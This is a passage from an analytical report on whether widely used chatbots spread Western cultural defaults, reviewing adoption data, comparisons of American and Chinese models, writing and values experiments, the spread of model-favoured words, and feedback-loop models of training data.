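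Free plans give access to people who can't pay, and OpenAI cites its free and low-cost plans as part of its effort to widen access. But free users have sometimes been limited to an older model. GPT-3.5 was the best one available to them when it performed so badly in Korean. In Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, smaller models relied less on the prompt's language as a cue. If free plans run smaller models, their users may get a stronger Western default than paying customers do.

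### Exposure and influence

All these figures measure exposure, meaning whether a person has used a product that could have given them a default answer. Microsoft counts someone who tried a chatbot once in three months the same as someone who uses it all day, and doesn't record what either of them asked. A programmer in Lagos who only fixes code may see hundreds of replies without a cultural assumption, while a neighbour who asks once how to handle a family quarrel may get a reply containing one that matters.

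According to OpenAI's data, people mostly use ChatGPT for practical guidance, writing and looking for information, and defaults can appear in all three. Messages about images and other media made up 7.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, and more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia, so the stereotypes that image systems add reach a growing audience. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

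The usage data still have large gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only plans that individuals manage themselves, so it excludes company accounts. It also misses the Kenyan bank's customers, who never open ChatGPT. Phone use is poorly measured too, because Microsoft has to estimate it largely from data collected on computers.

Even a perfect count of default answers would not measure their effect on users. A user can ignore the advice, rewrite the email or ask again with the country named. Adoption figures also don't record what people wrote or believed before they started using the models.

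### Where DeepSeek is the default choice

American products don't lead everywhere. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot and publishes its models under a licence that lets anyone adapt them. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and use was also strong in Iran. In these countries, American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get, so many users had little choice. DeepSeek's share stayed low in North America and Europe, and in places such as South Korea and Israel that had established alternatives.

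Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Its explanation is that the service is free, so users need no credit card, and that Huawei and other partners promoted it and built it into telecom services. A chatbot bundled with a phone contract has the same advantage as an assistant preinstalled on the phone. But DeepSeek may still have only a minority of African users. If its share elsewhere were 4%, for example, its African share would be 8% to 16%.

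The exact shares may be inaccurate. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* warns that Microsoft's adoption estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where its coverage is limited. The same problem probably affects the DeepSeek shares, and those are some of the countries where DeepSeek is strongest. The Chinese figure also seems high given the very large audiences of rivals such as ByteDance's Doubao. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI and presents DeepSeek's rise as part of a race between the United States and China. OpenAI's data can't correct these estimates because they exclude countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate.

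The chatbots spreading worldwide are largely American products. A Chinese alternative dominates in a few countries and has gained some use in Africa, but it is less clear whether its defaults differ from the American ones.

### Do Chinese models have different values?

Two studies found cultural differences between Western and Chinese models. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave multiple-choice psychological questionnaires to two versions of ChatGPT and two of ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Each company's models largely reflected the norms, values and habits of thought of its home culture. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared how Western and Chinese models rank social values. The Western models consistently favoured individualist values such as "Autonomy",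 while the Chinese ones favoured values about relationships, such as "Harmony".

In other tests, however, Chinese models showed Western leanings. DeepSeek V3.2 also leaned toward British and American answers in DiSCo, the test with questions about breakfast. All four Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the values map fell in its self-expressive half, along with the American ones. Sukiennik and colleagues found that Chinese models imitated Americans better than they imitated Chinese people.

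Part of the conflict arises because the studies compare different things. Suppose researchers score individualism from 0 to 100, and Chinese people average 40 and Americans 70. An American model scores 80 and a Chinese model 65. A study comparing the two models would find the Chinese one less individualist by 15 points. A study comparing models with people would find the Chinese model 5 points from Americans and 25 from Chinese people, so it leans American. Both would be correct. Tan and colleagues and Kan and colleagues looked mainly for differences between models, while the studies that found a shared lean compared models with people or counted whose answers the models chose.

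The subject of the questions probably matters too. Developers pay attention to how a model talks about values, and in China the law gives them a reason to. The government's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and harmony is one of the twelve on the official list. A Chinese model that ranks harmony above autonomy may have picked up a social norm from Chinese writing, or its developer may have trained it to comply with the rules. Those rules don't cover breakfast, so a model's answer about it is more likely to come from its pretraining text, which can be largely English even for a Chinese model, or from another company's chatbot through distillation.

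The language of the questions could produce the same split. DiSCo asked its questions only in English, which makes British and American answers more likely from any model. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, both American and Chinese models tended to follow the legal system that matched the language of the question. A study that questioned Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English could therefore find a large difference that had little to do with where the models were built.

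Tan and colleagues also studied only four models from two companies, so they can't easily separate a difference between China and the United States from one between Baidu and OpenAI. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may have become more alike by training on one another's output. Kan and colleagues attribute the difference they found to pretraining followed by human feedback. That is plausible, but Chinese and Western models differ in their data, raters, rules and developers, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of these factors.

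Researchers could settle this by asking several models from each country, and people in both countries, the same questions about values and everyday life, with the models tested in both languages. If the Chinese models' answers favoured harmony in English as well as Chinese, the difference would come from the models rather than the language of the questions. If their English answers also favoured soy milk over toast, the difference would extend beyond the subjects that developers and regulators care about.

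In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, people came up with more useful ideas for local tasks when the model came from their own culture. Their ideas were no more novel, and matching the model to the user's culture made no difference on global tasks. The researchers attribute the gain to flow, a state of absorbed concentration, and found the same pattern in a field study that used reports from employees and their supervisors. The benefit could come from knowledge or language rather than shared values, since a Chinese model may know more about China or write better Chinese.

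Neither American nor Chinese models match the local culture in most of the world. A student in Addis Ababa who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek may get a different answer about duty to parents, but has little reason to expect either model to suggest Ethiopian food when asked for breakfast ideas.

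## What AI use does to people's writing and values

Three experiments have tested how a model affects users when it suggests a few words, writes whole drafts, or converses with them. Each lasted a single session, so they can show effects during use or a few minutes later, but not the effects of months of use.

### Suggestions for Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. All participants had lived in one country their whole lives. 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, got suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared in grey as they typed, up to ten words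 at a time, and they could accept them by pressing Tab. The other 53 participants wrote without help.

The prompt gave GPT-4o the topic but not the writer's country. Its first food suggestion to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas.

To measure how similar the two groups' essays were, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity between every Indian essay and every American essay on the same topic. The 24 Indians and 29 Americans who wrote alone gave 696 pairs per topic, or 2,784 in all, with an average similarity of 0.48. With suggestions, the average was 0.54, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44). Essays also became more alike within each country (d = 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans).

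The significance tests treated the 2,784 pairs as separate observations, but only 53 people wrote the essays, so the results are less certain than the tiny p-values suggest. A second method supported the same conclusion. A program that guessed a writer's country from the embedding was right 91% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 84% when they wrote with them. For the emails, which don't mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time.

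Some essays written with AI suggestions also had less cultural detail. One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", phrases that could equally describe Christmas. An essay on biryani written without suggestions named a regional recipe and its side dishes, while one written with them praised "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these examples by hand and different people wrote them, so they show what a loss of detail might look like but not how common it was.

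The paper offers only weak evidence for its other conclusion, that the suggestions helped Americans more. With suggestions, Indians took 35% less time to finish (180 seconds instead of 278) and Americans took 30% less (161 instead of 232), which is not a significant difference. Americans come out ahead only in productivity per suggestion, which is a person's words per second divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they score lower even at the same speed. The measure also uses total speed instead of the speed gained, which lowers Indians' scores further because they wrote more slowly without suggestions.

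Indians relied on GPT-4o's suggestions more than Americans did to save a similar amount of time. About 53% of the text in their essays came from the model, compared with 42% for Americans.

### American style or the model's own?

Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with AI suggestions in one country with essays written without them in the other, to find out whether one group's writing was moving toward the other's or both were moving toward something else. The suggestions moved Indians' essays toward unassisted American essays (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' essays toward unassisted Indian ones (d = 0.12). The researchers conclude that AI pushes Indian writing toward Western styles.

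The same pattern could appear if the suggestions pulled everyone toward the model's own style. Suppose style had only two dimensions, with Indians at (0, 0), Americans at (10, 0) and the model at (7, 10). The model is farther from each group than they are from each other. If everyone moves halfway to the model, the Indians end up at (3.5, 5) and the Americans at (8.5, 5), and the distance between them falls from 10 to 5. The Indians are now 8.2 from the unassisted Americans, while the Americans are 9.9 from the unassisted Indians. Both groups have moved mostly along the second dimension, on which they didn't differ, but the result looks like Indians adopting American style.

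The experiment had no essays by GPT-4o alone on the same topics, which the researchers would have needed to tell these explanations apart. Suggestions raised the range of Indians' vocabulary to the American level and left Americans' unchanged, which fits the American explanation. But GPT-4o's own vocabulary may be about as varied as the Americans'.

An experiment with Americans suggests that the model's style is at least partly its own. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and 27 of those relied on it heavily. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays clustered in an area that contained no essays by people who wrote alone. The heavy users also used about half as many pronouns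 and more often took no side.

If the model simply wrote like an American, it couldn't move American users' writing away from American writing. But the heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may already have differed from the others, and the map reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. The result also doesn't rule out a Western lean in the model, because a style can be unlike anyone's and still be closer to American writing than to Indian writing, as in the example with coordinates.

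### Whole drafts of work emails

Drafting tools produce a whole text at once, whereas people using inline suggestions still write much of it themselves. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested what full-time employees in Japan and the United States did with such drafts. Each participant wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one asking for leave at short notice, one disagreeing with a plan and one turning down a task. They wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could press a button to generate a draft, which they could edit, send unchanged or ignore.

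The drafts came in two styles, based on a distinction by the anthropologist Edward Hall. In high-context communication, people leave much unsaid and soften their requests, while in low-context communication they are direct. The researchers counted signs of the high-context style per 100 words, including apologies, thanks, hedges and polite requests. When writing alone, the Japanese used more of these than the Americans, mainly apologies, polite requests and intensifiers such as "sincerely".

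The table shows how the count changed from the first email and how much of the final email came from the draft. It covers the 86 Japanese and 89 Americans who asked for both drafts.

| Writers | Draft | Change per 100 words | Text from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Low-context | −3.70 | 87% |
| Japanese | High-context | +0.23 | 90% |
| American | Low-context | −0.53 | 95% |
| American | High-context | +4.90 | 94% |

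Japanese employees sent blunter emails than usual when they got a blunt draft, and Americans apologised more when the draft was more apologetic. Participants always wrote the unassisted email first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones, but neither would make emails blunter or more apologetic depending on the draft.

Sakai and colleagues emphasise that drafts in the unfamiliar style caused much larger shifts. This is almost a matter of arithmetic. If a writer keeps a share r of the draft, then roughly

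shift = r × (draft's score − writer's usual score)

If two people each keep 90% of a draft that scores 12, someone who usually scores 11 shifts by 0.9, and someone who usually scores 7 shifts by 4.5. The shift therefore mostly measures how far the draft was from the writer's habits, and doesn't show that unfamiliar drafts are more persuasive. Japanese writers kept slightly less of the low-context draft, which suggests a little resistance, while American writers kept about the same amount of both drafts.

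The experiment also doesn't show that a Western default is changing Japanese email. For each situation, the researchers chose the pair of drafts that differed most in style. The low-context drafts all came from English prompts and the high-context drafts all came from Japanese prompts, and a translator then translated each into the other language. Across all the drafts they generated, Japanese prompts produced 10.5 high-context markers per 100 words and English prompts produced 7.8. A Japanese employee who prompts the model in Japanese would probably get a draft closer to the high-context version, which hardly changed the participants' emails.

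The experiment does show that people who ask for a draft send most of what they are given. Of the Japanese participants, 97% asked for both drafts, compared with 64% of the Americans. Some of those who declined said they wanted to write what they really felt, or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The main analysis leaves out everyone who declined, so it overstates how far American emails in general would shift.

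### Conversations about other people's dilemmas

A change in someone's writing, such as a more apologetic email, doesn't necessarily mean their values have changed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured both users' writing and their values. All 200 participants were adults in the United States, so the results can't show how people elsewhere would respond.

The session took about 29 minutes and had three parts. In each part, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice for the poster, and filled in a values questionnaire. One dilemma was about a better-paid job in another city, where the poster's partner didn't want to move. In the second part, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The prompt told the model to help them think without recommending anything, and it named no values. The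 other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the post. Nobody used AI in the first or third part.

The questionnaire asked people to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they resembled various described people. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so that the results showed priorities instead of a general habit of giving high ratings. They then calculated

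personal focus = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (C + T) / 2

O is openness to change, and E is self-enhancement, which covers success and power. C is conservation, which covers tradition and security, and T is self-transcendence, or concern for others. The weights 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions on each subject. Someone with O = 0.1, E = −0.6, C = −0.1 and T = 0.5 scores −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, so social values come first. The groups' averages started between −0.29 and −0.47.

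After the conversations, personal focus had risen more than in the comparison group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Most of the change came from self-enhancement. Concern for others fell relative to other values, but people's ratings of it barely changed. By the end of the third part, which took about six minutes, the differences from the comparison group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant.

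Rahman and colleagues connect the shift with earlier findings that models express Western values, and it fits the individualist lean that some audits have found in models' advice. But the researchers didn't test whether the models' messages favoured personal values. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary and could raise considerations that the summary left out. Discussing the job offer with a friend for ten minutes might have had the same effect, but the experiment had no group that did this. Even if the models did cause the shift, it would hardly count as Westernisation, because the participants were Americans and individualism is often attributed to their own culture.

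Although that effect faded quickly, conversations with AI can have lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats shifted people's moral judgements for two weeks. The experimenters had instructed the chatbot to shift those judgements, and neutral chats did not change them.

### Moving together without becoming alike

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether participants had become more similar to one another, since people can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. Suppose three people score −1, 0 and 1 on personal focus. If a conversation adds 0.4 to each score, they end at −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4. The average rises but the gaps stay the same, so this is a directional shift without homogenisation. If the conversation instead moves each person halfway to 0.4, they end at −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. The gaps halve and the average rises, so this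 is both homogenisation and a directional shift.

The researchers tested for homogenisation by measuring how far each person's set of four values was from the average of the others in the group. They found no sign that people's orders of priority were converging. Immediately after the conversations, these orders were slightly more varied relative to the comparison group. In the third part, people did become more alike relative to the comparison group in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but this was partly because the comparison group became less alike.

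The participants' written advice didn't converge either. Each person's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. People had asked different questions, so they borrowed different things from their conversations. With only 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small convergence.

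A study that measured only similarity would have found almost nothing here, even though the average person's priorities had moved. Agarwal and colleagues found that texts became more similar, but didn't test whether the writers' values changed. The concern with homogenisation is a loss of variety, whereas a shift in priorities could lead people everywhere to put more weight on personal success.

### Do users resist?

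A similar debate took place about American television in the 1980s, when *Dallas*, a soap opera about a rich Texan oil family, was a hit in much of the world. Katz and Liebes (1984) argued that the charge of cultural imperialism rests on the assumptions that the programme contains an American message, that viewers perceive it, and that viewers in different cultures perceive it in the same way. To test these, they had small groups of friends watch an episode and discuss it. The groups included Arabs, Russian immigrants, Moroccan Jews and kibbutz members in Israel, as well as Americans in Los Angeles.

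*Interacting With "Dallas"* (Katz and Liebes, 1990) describes how viewers overseas actively used the programme as a "forum" for thinking about their own identity. They compared the characters' morals with their own, playfully imagined themselves in unfamiliar roles, looked for manipulative messages and identified the formulas behind the plot. Someone could watch every episode and become more attached to their own family's way of life.

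AI users can be as active as television viewers, and they can also change what they are given. Agarwal and colleagues' participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, and no Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity that GPT-4o proposed. The share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was similar with suggestions (5 of 36) and without them (3 of 24). In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 55 people with access to the model refused to let it generate any of their essay. Essays by people who used it lightly or not at all resembled those by people without access.

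Users rely on AI less when something reminds them that it may have values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave 149 Indians and Americans writing tasks like those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Some of them first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. They relied on the AI's suggestions 20% less on average than people who saw no chart. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the chart probably worked as a general warning.

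But people can reject most suggestions and still be influenced by them. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study dismissed more than two thirds of the rejected suggestions within half a second, probably without reading them. The few they accepted still supplied about half of the text.

Editing an AI draft has limits too, even when people try to sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people who wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some alone and some by editing an AI draft. Editing made the drafts more like the writers' own style. But when compared using style-analysis software, the edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote alone. They were also closer to other participants' edited texts. The writers didn't seem to notice, and rated both kinds of text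 as equally true to their style.

The comparison with television is also limited. Viewers could reinterpret *Dallas* without repeating its dialogue, but people who accept an AI draft send it under their own name, and the colleague who receives the email can't see their private doubts about it. Viewers overseas also knew that *Dallas* was American, so they could compare "them" with "us", whereas a suggestion in grey type isn't labelled with a nationality.

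In *Patterns of Involvement in Television Fiction*, Liebes and Katz (1986) reported that overseas viewers seemed more involved in the programme than Americans were, and discussed whether involvement might make people more susceptible to its messages. They didn't claim that active viewers are immune to influence. Their research is a good reason not to infer from a model's Western lean that its users have changed, but it doesn't show how much people change when they write with a model every day.

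### What a longer trial would have to show

To show that AI changes people outside the West, a trial would have to follow them for months and test them without the model's help. Researchers could recruit office workers in India, Indonesia and Nigeria and randomly divide them into three groups. One would use an ordinary chatbot for work and advice, one would use a version adapted to local customs, and one would use no chatbot. Everyone would write emails, stories and advice unaided and answer questions about their values before the trial, at intervals during it, and some weeks after the first two groups had stopped using the chatbots.

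If chatbots have a lasting Western influence, users of the ordinary chatbot should move closer to American writing or values than people without one, and some of the difference should remain after they stop using it. Their unaided texts should also move toward American ones by more than a general drift toward the model's style could explain. To check this, researchers would need texts on the same topics by Americans and by the model alone. If users of the adapted chatbot moved just as far toward American writing, the local adaptations would have made no difference, and the cause might be something both versions share, such as a tidy, impersonal style.

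The researchers would need to report changes in the average separately from changes in the spread, both within each country and between countries. They should also test people in their own languages, since a change in someone's business English may not affect how they write to their mother.

Such a trial would have to be large. In a simple comparison of two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 to detect one of 0.1. Measuring everyone beforehand would reduce these numbers, but dropouts would raise them. Colleagues read and imitate one another's emails, so it would be better to assign whole offices rather than individuals to each group, which requires still more people.

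Keeping the third group away from chatbots for months may be impossible now that phones and email programs include them. Researchers could instead give some offices free subscriptions and training, then compare all the offices by their original assignment, whether or not people used what they were given. This would measure the effect of extra use rather than of any use, and that effect would probably be smaller and harder to detect. Changes in the words that whole populations use can be a sign of wider influence, but researchers would still need a comparison group.

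## Model language in public writing and in later training data

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the words that chatbots overuse have become more common in news in many languages. To identify these words, Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of each to continue, and compared its continuations with the journalists' own second halves.

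With equal numbers of human and model continuations, the measure of overuse for each word is

log prevalence ratio = ln((c_M + ½) / (c_H + ½))

where c_M and c_H are the numbers of model and human continuations that contain the word near the start. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists', which gives ln(5180.5 / 16.5) = 5.75. The model was therefore about 314 times as likely to use it. The added halves prevent division by zero for words such as "additionally", which the model used 421 times and the journalists never. The format may explain some of that gap, because the journalists' halves finish a sentence, while the model could finish it quickly and start another.

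The lists for different languages had a lot in common. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18. But Juzek chose concepts that were already prominent in English, and didn't count how many lists an arbitrary concept would appear in. A second test used embeddings to find the closest match in each language's list for each of the 20 most overused English words. The average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for random English words, so the overlap is real but modest. Similarity also varied between companies' models. In English, Claude Haiku's ranking of overused words had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT's, while Gemini's had a correlation of 0.46 with GPT's.

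Juzek then checked how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in the news before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average. The frequency of baseline words, which the model and the journalists had used about equally often, fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, with increases of 89% in Romanian, 71% in German and 26% in English. They became less common in the other eight, including drops of 22% to 33% in Persian, Japanese and Korean.

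The news archive doesn't record which outlet each sentence came from, so a change in the mix of outlets could look like a change in language. Baseline words only partly solve this. If the archive took in fewer match reports and more press releases about start-ups, "innovative" would become more common even if AI had no effect. And even if chatbots caused the whole rise, the archive doesn't show whether reporters pasted in chatbot sentences or picked up the word and used it themselves.

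### Using a model's words and adopting them

*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21 million scientific abstracts and found that in 2024 the vocabulary became denser and the sentences simpler. The change was larger for Chinese authors in China than for authors with English names in the United States and Britain. ChatGPT made the same kinds of change when the researchers had it polish 1,000 Chinese authors' abstracts from 2020. Polishing drafts this way would produce the trend even if authors' own writing habits stayed the same.

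Some of the convergence in academic English began before chatbots. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained a program to guess an author's language background from an abstract, choosing among eight groups. Its accuracy fell from 73% for papers up to 2015 to 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025, but most of the drop came before 2023, while machine translation was improving.

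In the same study, a second program became much worse at recognising British authors and mostly misclassified them as American, which is consistent with an American default. But European authors also began using fewer articles such as "the", as East Asian authors already did, which is hard to call Americanisation.

Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have adopted a word, because nobody can paste text into a live conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared about 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became about 16% more common on average, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. "Surpass" and "boast" became more than twice as common, but "crucial" and "realm" became less common. "Align" also became more common, perhaps because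 the guests were talking about AI alignment. The overall increase was much smaller than in scientific writing, where some of these words had spiked, so much of the written increase probably comes from text that models wrote or edited.

### What a synthetic control can attribute

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, which comparing two periods can't show. In the latest version of the study, they used 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as spontaneous conversation.

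For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers looked for other words whose use had followed a similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They combined these into a weighted average that tracked the favoured word as closely as possible. Suppose "delve" had closely followed 60% of one word's frequency plus 40% of another's. If those words later appear in 2% and 1% of episodes, the expected figure for "delve" is 1.6% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 1%). If "delve" appears in 2.3%, it is about 44% above expectation.

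That was the actual estimate for science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with an uncertainty range of 22% to 63%. "Delve" was also about 30% more common than expected in education and business podcasts, but slightly less common than expected in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all earlier than the real one, they found no such rise.

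These checks make a coincidence unlikely, since another cause would have to appear at about the same time and increase the use of the same words. The method still assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the comparison words. Yakura and colleagues therefore excluded close synonyms and chose words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, but they can't rule out some effect. The method also can't show how a word reached a speaker, who may have picked it up from a chatbot, an article or a friend.

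An experiment with 496 participants showed that people can pick up words directly from a chatbot. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from one another in much the same way. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts longer than a few minutes.

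People can pick up the same vocabulary from models without coming to share the same values. An Indonesian columnist, for example, could adopt the word "emphasise" and use it to write about the importance of obeying one's parents. Juzek also cautions that the spread of the same concepts in many languages does not make those languages more alike overall. These studies show that models can influence how people speak, which makes it more plausible that assumptions spread the same way, but nobody has yet traced a cultural assumption from a model into public speech.

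### An illustration of the feedback loop

Developers train new models partly on recent text, some of which older models wrote. A Western lean in the older models' writing can therefore pass to the new ones.

Suppose 60% of what people write about family disputes treats them as a matter of personal choice. A model trained on this text uses that framing 15 percentage points more often, so 75% of the time. Post-training can exaggerate a lean in this way, though not always. The next corpus is 30% model text and 70% human text, so

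next corpus share = 0.7 × human share + 0.3 × (current corpus share + 15 points)

After the first round, the framing's share of the corpus is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 75% = 64.5%. The next model, trained on that corpus, uses the framing 79.5% of the time, which raises the share to 65.9%. Each increase is 30% of the one before, so if human writing stays at 60%, the share settles at about 66% (60 + 0.3 × 15 / 0.7).

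Now suppose that human writers also move a tenth of the way toward the model's output in each round.

| Round | Human writing stays at 60% | Human writing drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 66.4% | 85.3% |

With drift, the share keeps rising past 66%, by about two points a round, toward 100%. People's writing moves toward the model's, and the next model starts from there and adds its 15 points again. A slower drift would only delay this. The outcome therefore depends on whether human writing stays anchored to something other than model output.

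The history of "delve" suggests that people sometimes move away from a model's language. The word's use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology and 30% below it in business. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI writing. In the illustration, if writers are also drawn back toward 60% three times as strongly as they are drawn toward the model, the share settles at about 74%.

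OpenAI's GPT-3.5 greatly overused "delve" when it edited scientific abstracts, but GPT-5 uses it less than people do, so the added 15 points may not be permanent either. However, a framing is harder to notice than an odd verb. Readers who joke about "delve" may not notice that family advice assumes personal choice comes first.

### Models of knowledge collapse and lock-in

Results in published simulations also depend on what keeps people using sources other than AI. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates people who learn either from the full range of knowledge or from a cheaper AI that leaves out everything far from the average. What they learn becomes public knowledge. When the AI option was 20% cheaper, public knowledge ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when the two options cost the same.

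That result depends on new generations assuming that existing public knowledge is all there is. Without such generations, rare knowledge became scarcer but the loss didn't grow over time, much as the share in the illustration stops at 66%. The loss was also smaller when people quickly noticed the value of rare knowledge and sought it out. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model in which, similarly, knowledge collapses only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs.

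Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled how a group could become sure of something false. People tell an AI what they believe, the AI combines their beliefs, and they treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They then report their new, more confident beliefs to the AI. The group locks in a false belief when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

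where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people, any weights above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how the AI combines people's beliefs. If the AI gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, as in a simple average, the product would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. In the model, people never talk to one another, and the AI learns only from them.

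Qiu and colleagues found mixed results in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They measured the variety of concepts about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over about a year, that variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each time a new version replaced an old one, but they aren't certain why. The messages also show what people asked about, which may not be what they believed.

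If the loop were already narrowing what models produce, newer models should make less varied claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found the opposite in most of the model families they tested. They collected 70 million claims by 27 models on 155 topics and calculated

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i. Two equally common claims score 2, while a 90–10 split scores only 1.4. Diversity generally rose over three years, and GPT-5 had the highest score, 2,621. The first 40 Google results for each topic still scored higher, at 3,110.

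This is good evidence against a general collapse so far, but a model can make more varied claims and still lean toward one culture. On topics from five of eight countries, the models reproduced significantly more of the content in English Wikipedia than in the local-language version, and the reverse was not true for any country. All the prompts were in English, which probably contributed to this difference.

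### Machine text in small languages

Human writing does the least to offset machine-generated text in languages with little text online. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examined 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages, each with a translation in at least one other language. Sentences that existed in many languages tended to be worse translations, which suggests that machines had produced them. In small languages, sentences that existed in many languages made up most of the translated sentences and a large share of all the text the researchers found.

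Much of this text seems to have started as low-quality English articles, written to earn advertising money, on subjects such as how to be taken more seriously at work or what new boat owners should know. A model that learns a small language from such pages may learn the manners of an English-speaking office along with the grammar. The pages date from 2017 to 2020, so the practice began before ChatGPT.

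Wikipedia influences models more than its size suggests, because developers often give it extra weight in training. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports volunteers' estimates that 40% to 60% of the articles in four African-language editions are uncorrected machine translations. In the Inuktitut edition, the magazine estimates that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contain machine-made passages. These estimates are rough, and a translated article about chemistry may carry no cultural assumptions. But a corpus with so much machine text has less human writing to counteract the model's defaults. If model text made up 60% of the corpus in the illustration instead of 30%, the share would settle at 82.5% rather than 66%, even if human writing never changed.

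### Filtering, new human text and local sources

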